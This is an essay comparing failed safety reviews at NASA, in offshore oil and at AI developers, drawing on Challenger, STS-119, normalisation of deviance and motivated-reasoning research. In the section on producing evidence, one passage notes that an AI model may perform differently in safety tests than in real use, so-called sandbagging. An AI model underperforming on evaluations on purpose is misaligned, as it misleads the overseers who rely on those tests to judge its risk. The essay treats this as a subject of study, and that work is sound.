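# How internal safety reviews fail, and whether remedies from high-hazard industries work for AI developers

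## What an internal safety review decides and how it can fail

In an internal safety review, an organisation uses its own evidence to decide whether its system is safe enough to proceed with a step such as launching a spacecraft, starting up an oil platform or releasing an AI model. The reviewers mostly work for the organisation that built the system, or for its contractors, and they know it better than any outsider does. However, deadlines, budgets and relationships with colleagues can influence their judgment.

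Investigators of several major accidents found that people inside the organisation had seen the danger beforehand, and that the review had let the system go ahead anyway. Psychologists and sociologists have offered competing explanations for this. Engineers and regulators in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and the navy have tried various remedies. The companies that train the most capable AI models now run safety reviews too, and it is an open question whether these remedies would work for them.

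### Three reviews

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA held a flight readiness review. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger described a process with four levels of management. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres received those certificates, and the programme manager above them obtained an endorsement from every part of the shuttle programme. About two weeks before the flight, the head of space flight chaired a final conference. A separate management team took over for the last 48 hours before launch. Kohut and Cohen (2013) report in *Getting to "Yes"* that engineers usually settled the technical questions before the conference, which mostly ended in a unanimous "go".

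An offshore platform in British waters needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The requirement came from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea. Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore division, described the drafting of the first rules in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how bad each one is, and arranged suitable controls. It normally sends the case to the authorities six months before starting work, and may not start until they accept the case.

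An AI developer's safety review considers whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with tests for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of company leaders uses the results to make a recommendation, which top management accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers.

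### Five steps, and an error at each

These procedures look different but follow the same steps. People produce evidence, interpret it, pass it upwards, decide, and look again after the decision. We can compare a failed review of a rocket with a failed review of a language model by identifying the step at which each went wrong.

One shuttle mission illustrates most of them. In November 2008, a valve that regulated hydrogen flow broke while the shuttle Endeavour was climbing to orbit. The other valves compensated and Endeavour landed safely, but an X-ray and an inspection showed that a fragment had snapped off a plug inside the valve. On another flight, such a fragment might puncture a hydrogen line. The next mission, STS-119, needed three readiness reviews before launch. Kohut and Cohen described the process as a success in NASA's own magazine, which is a reason for some caution about their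 account, though they did report the awkward moments.

The most awkward problem was in how the evidence was produced. During the second review, an engineer, Gene Grush, learned by phone that one of the test sites had used the wrong material, with particles softer than a real fragment would be. He had to tell more than a hundred people that the good results no longer erred on the side of caution. Evidence can also fall short because nobody runs a test, or because a test leaves out conditions the system will meet. For AI developers, test results are also harder to interpret. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it. Unlike a valve, a model may also perform differently in a safety test from how it performs in real use, which OpenAI studies under the name "sandbagging".

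A review fails at interpretation when people draw the wrong conclusion from sound data. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and its contractor had come to treat the faulty booster joint that destroyed Challenger as an acceptable flight risk. In the STS-119 review, engineers openly disagreed about interpretation. Some thought the analysis showed a low enough risk of a puncture, while others doubted the data and pointed out that nobody yet knew why the valve had cracked.

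A safety review can fail because a finding never reaches the people who decide. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that a project manager had waived a launch constraint on the boosters for six flights in a row. This can happen even when nobody hides anything. A summary can leave out a caveat, or the group that holds the data may report to a different manager.

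Reviewers make an error of decision when they have the facts but ask the wrong question or set the wrong standard. The second STS-119 review lasted nearly fourteen hours, and a chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined". The chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, gave the teams forty minutes to confer and then polled them. The engineering and safety organisations answered that they did not have an adequate "flight rationale", NASA's term for the argument that a flight is acceptably safe, and Discovery stayed on the ground. A chairman who took the undetermined entries to mean that there was no problem would have made an error of decision.

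Repeat reviews matter because the evidence keeps changing. After the second review, engineers found they could screen the plugs for cracks with an electrical probe, which they had first dismissed because its head was too large for the valve. The third review approved the flight on 6 March 2009, and Discovery completed it safely. New evidence can also count against a system. The broken valve on Endeavour was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and a complacent team might have taken it as proof that the remaining valves were safe enough.

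A safety review can fail by treating an approval as settled, so that no later finding reopens it. Offshore dangers often develop slowly, and *Safety cases*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers how operators should account for ageing when they carry out a thorough review of an installation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company had earlier thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. After further tests, it concluded that the model did, which made stronger safeguards necessary.

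### Burden of proof

The deciders rarely have complete evidence when they meet, so much depends on what happens if neither side can prove its case. That is determined by the burden of proof, the rule for whether those who say the system is safe must prove it or those who say it is unsafe must.

A small calculation shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 unit, an accident causes a loss of 200, and the delay would remove the danger. If *p* is the chance of an accident, going ahead has an expected loss of 200 × *p*, so halting is better once *p* exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. If the reviewers will halt only when the objectors prove that an accident is more likely than not, they are tolerating a chance of up to 50%, a hundred times that threshold. An engineer who puts the chance at 10% loses the argument under that rule, although going ahead would mean an expected loss of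 20 units to avoid a loss of 1.

The gap widens with the size of the possible accident:

| Cost of an accident (delay = 1) | Halting is worth it above | Excess risk under a "more likely than not" rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 10 times |
| 200 | 0.5% | 100 times |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 times |

Real decisions are more complicated than this calculation. If a delay would remove only half the danger, the threshold in the main example doubles to 1%. Delays can also create hazards, and people disagree about how bad an accident would be. No one knows *p* to within half a percentage point, and a good record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If the true risk were 2% per flight, four times the original 0.5% threshold, the chance of 34 flights in a row without an accident would still be about even. But none of these complications comes close to justifying a 50% standard when an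 accident would be two hundred times worse than a delay.

In the STS-119 reviews, those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe. Steve Altemus, the director of engineering at Johnson Space Center, told the first review that his engineers could not say how likely a plug was to break. Under NASA's rule, that was enough reason to wait, but it would not have been if the objectors had had to show that the flight was dangerous. The offshore regulations put the burden of proof on the operator by law.

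Under OpenAI's framework, the burden of proof changes once the company judges that a model has reached a "High" level of dangerous capability. From then on, reviewers must be confident in the safeguards before they recommend release. Before then, if the automated tests stay below their preset thresholds, reviewers may conclude that the model lacks the capability and ask for nothing further. At this earlier stage, a lack of evidence of danger can be enough to conclude that a model is not dangerous, so a weak test does more harm than it would under a rule that made the developer prove the model harmless.

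### Production pressure

Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on people who judge safety. Shuttle managers wanted STS-119 to fly before mid-March because a Russian Soyuz was due at the space station later that month, and missing the slot would have meant reworking other launches. Gerstenmaier explained these consequences towards the end of the second review. Kohut and Cohen report that a few participants took this as pressure to approve the flight, while others thought he was giving them necessary context.

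Both reactions make sense. Delays have drawbacks, and a good decision takes them into account. In the worked example, the schedule should affect the 1 unit of loss from a delay, but not *p*. The harm begins when people who badly need a March launch believe the valve is sounder than they would have thought under a looser schedule. An observer will find it hard to tell whether a manager has weighed the schedule or let it change their view of the valve, and the manager may not know either.

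AI developers face the same pressure. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer requirements slow its releases, and Constantin put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The company must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

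### Distorted judgement, fraud and ignorance

Pressure explains why people might want a "yes", but not how honest and competent people reach one against the evidence. There are three main accounts of how this happens. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it. Motivated reasoning is applying a laxer standard to evidence that supports the conclusion one wants, without meaning to deceive. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, occurs when members of a cohesive group agree prematurely because their wish for unanimity keeps them from properly weighing alternatives.

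Each of these failures calls for a different remedy, though accident reports and commentary often group them together as "bad culture". A team that has grown used to a fault needs someone to compare it with the original standard. If a manager's career depends on the launch, someone without that stake should weigh the evidence. People who keep their doubts to themselves in meetings need a safe way to voice them, such as a confidential hotline, but a hotline will not help engineers who no longer have doubts.

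All three are distortions of judgement. They differ from fraud, in which people know that the evidence points to danger and conceal or misstate it. Audits and prosecution are suited to fraud, but they do little to correct people who believe what they sign. Distorted judgement also differs from ignorance. Faults sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw, which more candour in the review could not have revealed, though better research and testing might have. Ignorance has to be judged for the organisation as well as for the person who signed, since Challenger's launch officials did not know about the waivers but others at NASA did.

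The phone call about the soft particles shows how little separates these explanations. Before the call, the STS-119 engineers were ignorant of the flaw in their test. An engineer who took the call and knowingly presented the old results as valid would have committed fraud. If he had wanted the launch and convinced himself that the softer particles were close enough, that would have been motivated reasoning. If the teams had seen so many valves return cracked that a particle's hardness no longer seemed worth mentioning, that would have been normalisation of deviance. If he and other doubters had kept quiet because the group seemed to be settling on "go", that would have been groupthink. The board would have seen the same chart in every case, so an investigator would need the notes, emails and testimony to tell which explanation was right.

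## Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas burned through a seal in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had been finding heat damage on such seals since 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan reconstructed their decisions from NASA's files and concluded that engineers and managers had gradually come to regard the damage as normal through a series of documented decisions.

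### How an anomaly becomes the baseline

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes a sequence that the booster team repeated for years. After a flight, the engineers found damage that the design did not predict, and at first they treated it as an increased risk. They looked for the cause, usually found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and showed with tests and calculations that the part could tolerate damage of that size. They then classified the part as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended the next launch. If the shuttle came back safely, their analysis became the baseline. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had last accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none.

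Suppose a team never accepts damage more than 20% worse than the worst it has already accepted. After ten such decisions, it could be flying with about six times the original damage (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), although nobody approved a large increase at any one step.

The shuttle programme was prone to normalising deviance. Nobody had built a reusable spacecraft like it before, so engineers expected to repair something after every flight. Most of the early flights came back with their booster seals intact, and the cases of damage seemed unrelated. Vaughan argues that damage on every flight, or a sudden increase, would have been a much stronger warning.

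Funding pressure and NASA's procedures also mattered. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself, and a long halt for more testing would have undermined that promise. Vaughan found that the team followed NASA's procedures closely, which reassured them that their conclusions were right.

### The O-ring record

Each booster consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint. At ignition, pressure inside the booster forced the joint slightly open, and the primary O-ring had to move to fill the gap within a fraction of a second.

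A primary O-ring first eroded on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. In December 1982 NASA put the seal in its "Criticality 1" category, for parts that have no back-up and whose failure could destroy the vehicle. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including nine of the last ten.

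Two findings in 1985 were worse than anything the team had accepted before. In January, a flight whose O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, came back with jet-black grease between them, a sign that hot gas had got past the primary O-ring. Later that year, engineers found that a primary O-ring on another flight had failed to seal and gas had eroded the secondary. The second finding led to the launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then waived for flight after flight.

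Meanwhile, senior managers heard less about the problem. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the Presidential Commission that one early readiness review had included figures for the erosion and recorded limited concern. A review in early 1985 referred back to that analysis, and later ones noted only that the erosion had recurred and was not a concern. The booster project did not count erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered NASA's system for tracking anomalies between flights.

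Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the Space Shuttle's boosters, had not got used to the problem with the joints. In July 1985 he warned the company's head of engineering in a memo that a joint failure could kill people. However, the official assessment remained "Acceptable Risk", and anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to argue against that assessment.

### The night before the launch

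On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. That evening, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA staff at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Boisjoly explained that cold hardens the rubber, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The primary O-ring would take longer to seal, and by the time gas got past it, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary O-ring to work. His tests gave him confidence in the secondary only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition.

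Bob Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later said he had complained that Thiokol wanted a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

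Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes to talk in private, and the company muted its line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Boisjoly testified that they did not poll the engineers, none of whom had spoken in favour of launching.

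The managers reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Both claims relied on what NASA and Thiokol had already accepted. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected in his appendix to its report that the design did not allow for any erosion. Erosion therefore meant that the design had already failed, he argued, and it made no sense to call the remaining rubber a safety factor. The claim about the secondary O-ring contradicted NASA's own classification, which had treated the seal as having no back-up since 1982.

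Lund changed his position during the private discussion. He told the commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not have met that standard even with perfect knowledge. As Feynman put it to Boisjoly at the hearing, five of the seals did not fail on launch day, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers were claiming that cold made a failure more likely, which was a good reason to wait only if those who wanted to launch bore the burden of proof.

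### Structural secrecy

When the line reopened, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to Vaughan, people at the NASA sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and those engineers did not know that people at the NASA sites had been expecting a cancellation.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labour, the hierarchy and the distance between sites keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had 60 million parts. Senior reviewers could not check the analysis behind each part, so they relied on the team responsible for it. They challenged that team aggressively, but only on the material it presented. Vaughan also found that rules meant to spread information widely could backfire by giving people more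 paperwork than they could read.

The events of the next morning fit her description. At about five o'clock, Mulloy and Reinartz told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He did not pass the matter on to Aldrich, because Reinartz reported to Aldrich and Lucas did not. Mulloy did not tell Aldrich either, because he thought people at his own level had settled it. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

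Structural secrecy explains why Aldrich let the launch go ahead, but it is a much weaker explanation for the actions of Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz, who had heard the engineers' full argument.

### Mistake or gamble

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalled that the commission's report had led her to expect a story of misconduct, in which "amoral, calculating managers" ignored a known danger. Researchers on corporate crime use "amoral calculator" for a manager who deliberately breaks a rule after weighing the gains against the likely penalty. But after reading the files in the National Archives, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake.

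Her main evidence is that the managers followed NASA's procedures, which she found was true even of the actions that the commission had treated as violations. The booster team had also defended its assessments to hostile reviewers for years, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were hiding a risk it knew it was taking. She adds that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe.

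The dispute has practical consequences. Vaughan wanted regulators to pay more attention to schedules, budgets and the flow of information, because punishment does little to change people who believe they are acting properly.

Participants gave conflicting accounts of the evening. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data because NASA found the recommendation unacceptable. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break itself. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times, in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, reported emotional testimony from four engineers about how NASA's experts had attacked their data. NASA officials replied that the data "didn't hold together". The commission largely sided with the engineers and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed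 themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

Vaughan's point about the rules is also weaker than it looks. While Thiokol's line was muted, McDonald argued with Mulloy about whether anyone had qualified the booster to fly below 40°F (4°C). Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool even in hours of extreme cold, while the O-rings would get cold. If Mulloy was right about the wording, he had followed the rule, but McDonald still had a good case that the launch was unsafe. Similarly, NASA required project managers to report critical problems upwards, but let them judge which problems were critical.

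Even so, the testimony gives little support to the idea that managers gambled deliberately. Boisjoly said that management was under a lot of pressure and had made a very tough decision, and he accepted its right to make one. The evidence better fits managers who pressed a contractor until it gave the answer they wanted, and then believed that answer. Vaughan's theory is most convincing about the years from 1981 to 1985, when even Boisjoly's charts included a rationale for flying with eroded seals. It is less convincing about the final evening, because the engineers recognised that the cold was new and said so. Production pressure and the reversed burden of proof explain more of what happened that evening.

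### What 24 successful flights could show

The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a loss rate as high as about one flight in nine. Let *p* be the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight, and assume that it stays constant and that flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%.

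Feynman found that estimates inside NASA differed enormously. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 a flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He remarked that the managers' figure would allow a launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. The 24 safe flights did almost nothing to settle the disagreement:

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
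|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

The successful flights were only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers' risk estimate was right as if the engineers' was. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 100, and about 300,000 such flights to support the managers' figure.

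The calculation also favours NASA, because it assumes the 25th flight was like the others. None of the first 24 flights had O-rings colder than 53°F, so they provided little evidence about a launch near freezing.

The engineers had better evidence about temperature, but nobody assembled it in time. The argument in the teleconference relied on comparing two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The comparison left out the undamaged flights. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all 23 flights with usable data. Heat had damaged O-rings in the main joints on all four flights below 65°F (18°C) and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been 35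 in 8,855, or about 0.4%.

Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), falling to about 2% at 60°F (16°C). Even a 2% risk of disaster would have been alarming. The 13% figure is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22°F below the coldest earlier flight. They also did the analysis after the accident, when everyone knew to examine temperature. But Thiokol's engineers had already singled out temperature the night before the launch, and anyone with the flight records could have drawn the chart.

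### Telling drift from learning

Organisations also relax standards for good reasons. The first rules for a new technology are partly guesses, and experience may show that some are stricter than necessary. An observer therefore cannot identify normalisation of deviance just from the fact that a standard was relaxed.

Two related ideas describe processes different from normalisation of deviance. Scott Snook introduced "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In his account, the written procedures stay the same while each unit gradually adapts its practice, until units that now work differently have to rely on each other. At NASA, by contrast, people followed the procedures and the official assessment changed. Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes a broader process in which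 a whole organisation moves towards danger through small adjustments to competition and scarce resources. That can happen without any visible warning, whereas Vaughan's theory requires that people saw a warning and reinterpreted it.

Before an accident, the best evidence of whether a team is normalising deviance is what it has learned between one decision and the next. A team that is learning can explain why the damage occurs and predict how bad it will be next time, and it tightens its standard when a prediction fails. Vaughan writes that the booster engineers knew the joints were working but not why they worked as they did. When gas reached a secondary O-ring in 1985, the team imposed a launch constraint and then waived it.

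It also matters whether the team has run tests that could have failed under the conditions it is about to face. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission about two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked whether those tests had used an actual joint, he said they had not. The coldest test he knew of that included both the O-ring and its protective putty was at 40°F. The engineers on STS-119, by contrast, found a way to check the actual valves for cracks before they agreed to fly.

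Another warning sign is a safety margin measured from the worst damage so far, because the limit then loosens whenever the damage gets worse. Standards that only ever loosen are also a bad sign, though not a conclusive one, since careful engineers often begin with a rule they know is too strict. A fall in anomaly reports is ambiguous too. Dillon, Rogers and colleagues (2013), cited by Sedlar and colleagues, found that reports declined in the years before the loss of the shuttle Challenger, and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. They suspected that engineers had stopped reporting problems they no longer found unusual. To confirm this, one would have to check whether engineers had fixed each problem that disappeared from the reports.

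By these tests, the first decision to keep flying after erosion looks like reasonable learning, because there was only one case and the engineers thought they had found its cause. By the summer of 1985 the record looked much more like drift, because the damage was more frequent and more serious and the team still could not predict it. An outsider could have seen this without hindsight, and could apply the same tests to an AI developer that revises its safety policy.

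### Evidence from other industries

Writers on safety have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, railways, oil rigs and many other settings. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed this literature for high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 and kept 33 of the 147 distinct papers they found. They excluded papers that were off topic or that they could not obtain in full, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. The lead author coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes: the growing acceptance of risk, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings.

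They combined these themes into a cycle. A deviation saves time or money and nothing bad follows, so people perceive less risk and deviate again, unless someone reacts to a near miss. For example, train drivers in one study had come to interpret signals in ways that let them go faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. In another, experienced pilots had grown used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than novices.

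The review shows that people in many industries find the concept useful, but it cannot show how often normalisation happens or how often it causes accidents. Thirteen of the 33 papers were purely conceptual, and most of the others analysed accidents or other incidents. Sedlar and colleagues did not score the papers' quality because they judged the usual tools unsuited to conceptual work and case studies. They also searched for papers that already used the concept, so finding it in every industry is unsurprising. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies the concept to AI companies, cites the review as consistent evidence from every sector it examined, which is more than the review can support.

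Hindsight is a problem for the whole literature. If an organisation accepts 200 anomalies and one of them causes a disaster, investigators will trace that one back and find memos in which sensible people persuaded themselves to accept it. They would probably find similar memos for many of the other 199, but nobody investigates those. Vaughan was aware of this problem and used documents written before the accident to try to reconstruct how each decision had looked at the time. This makes her account of Challenger more trustworthy, but it covers a single case, which she chose because it ended badly.

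A better test would start with every anomaly that an organisation has accepted. Researchers would record in advance which ones showed signs of drift, such as damage that the engineers could not predict, and then check whether those went wrong more often than the rest. Going by Sedlar and colleagues' descriptions, none of the 33 papers did this.

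## Motivated reasoning

Normalisation of deviance only partly explains why managers decided, on the evening before the Challenger launch, that it was safe to fly. Their decision better fits a process that the psychologist Ziva Kunda described in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They accept the conclusion if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a neutral observer.

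### The limits of wishful thinking

Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In one experiment with extraverts and introverts, she and two colleagues led some participants to think that extraversion was beneficial and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion would help them, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

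A manager who wants a launch will struggle to believe a part is safe when it has just exploded on the test stand, but will find it much easier when the test results are mixed, and the evidence in safety reviews often is. Expertise may not help much, since an experienced engineer can think of more reasons to discount a bad result.

People rarely realize they are reasoning this way. They check their argument and find it coherent, but they do not notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity."

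Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. It resembles motivated reasoning but requires no stake in the answer. An engineer with nothing to gain from a launch may check only whether a valve works as expected, because a colleague said it was sound. Giving that engineer a different starting belief might solve the problem, but doing the same for a motivated reviewer would leave the motive in place.

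Unlike liars, who know that their conclusion is wrong or unsupported, motivated reasoners believe theirs. They would probably give the same answer in private, even if they were paid for accuracy.

Kunda acknowledged a serious objection to earlier research on motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, several psychologists pointed out that people who reach flattering conclusions may simply have started with different beliefs. For example, a student who expects to do well may have done well before. The same objection applies to accident reports, because managers who wanted to proceed usually also had years of experience suggesting that the system worked.

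### Experiments on people paid to judge

Researchers can avoid this objection by giving people a stake at random. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed experiments in which they and their colleagues did this with a mock lawsuit. Participants were randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and all read the same file on a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver. They were offered a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle.

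In another version, some participants learned their roles only after reading the file. About 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that much of the bias arose while people read the evidence, before they had to argue about it.

Motivated reasoning affects professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

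The eight-point difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the employers were imaginary, and the auditors had good reason to be careful because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

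This experiment could not show whether the auditors believed their answers. Moore and his colleagues therefore recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company for sale was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors, so they had nothing to gain from misreporting their beliefs. The sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

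The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.1 million, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment with the same set-up, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

The way agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Agents on a flat fee also favoured their clients, and in the third experiment, agents who never met their clients did too. Removing reviewers' bonuses may not fix a safety review, since working for one side may be enough to bias them. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship.

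The agents may also have stayed close to their client's figure simply because they had seen it first, as people often do with any number they have just considered. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two sides, which remained in the second experiment after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the client's figure.

### What reduces the bias

Paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias in the lawsuit or in the company valuations. The bonuses were small, and larger ones might do more. But a bonus helps only people who know that their estimate needs correcting and by how much.

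Warning participants about the bias did little. When Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues described it to them before they negotiated, the participants expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that disclosing a conflict of interest could even make an auditor more biased, and that investors cannot accurately allow for the conflict once it is disclosed.

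Requiring people to justify their judgements to others is more promising. Kunda described experiments by Philip Tetlock in which this reduced bias, but only if people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. Most participants in this line of research had no preferred answer, so it is unclear how well the method would work on someone who badly wanted a launch. The effect also depends on the audience, because people tend to move towards the known views of those they answer to.

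The most encouraging result came from the lawsuit experiments, in which some participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. About 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who did not. A mock lawsuit is very different from a launch decision, but a safety review could easily copy the exercise.

### Where it enters a safety review

An engineer can bias a review through the choice of test, before any results arrive. For example, the two cold tests that Lawrence Mulloy cited in defence of the Challenger launch left out the joint itself. Each simplification in a test may have a sensible justification, and people who hope for a pass have less reason to ask whether it removed the danger from the test.

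If a threshold is worded vaguely, such as "no significant damage", reviewers can decide what "significant" means after they know how much damage there is. AI developers would have the same freedom if they set the pass mark for a dangerous-capability test after seeing the score.

Reviewers also have to decide when to stop looking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, whose work Kunda discussed, proposed that people with different goals may follow the same line of reasoning but stop at different points. The Challenger teleconference followed this pattern, with participants deliberating for another half-hour after a recommendation not to launch, then ending the meeting once the recommendation was to launch.

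A team that questions only bad results can end up approving an unsafe system, even when each decision looks reasonable. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any single run of a test. The team accepts a pass immediately, but after a failure someone suspects a faulty sensor and asks for another run, up to three runs in all. The probability that the system fails all three is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so it passes 48.8% of the time without anyone falsifying a result.

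Extra runs also help safe systems, so we need to compare the two. If a safe system passes 80% of single runs, and the runs are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Unsafe system passes | Safe system passes | How many times likelier a pass is for the safe system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Up to three runs, stopping at the first pass | 48.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 |
| Always three runs, at least two passes needed | 10.4% | 89.6% | 8.6 |

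If a team stops testing at the first pass, that pass is half as informative as one from a single run, even though the team has done more testing. If the team always does three runs and counts them all, a pass becomes more than twice as informative.

A team should repeat a test if a sensor was broken. But a broken sensor can also produce a false pass, so the team should look for faults just as hard after a pass as after a failure. Setting the number of runs in advance and reporting every result to the decision-makers also helps.

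### Nimrod XV230

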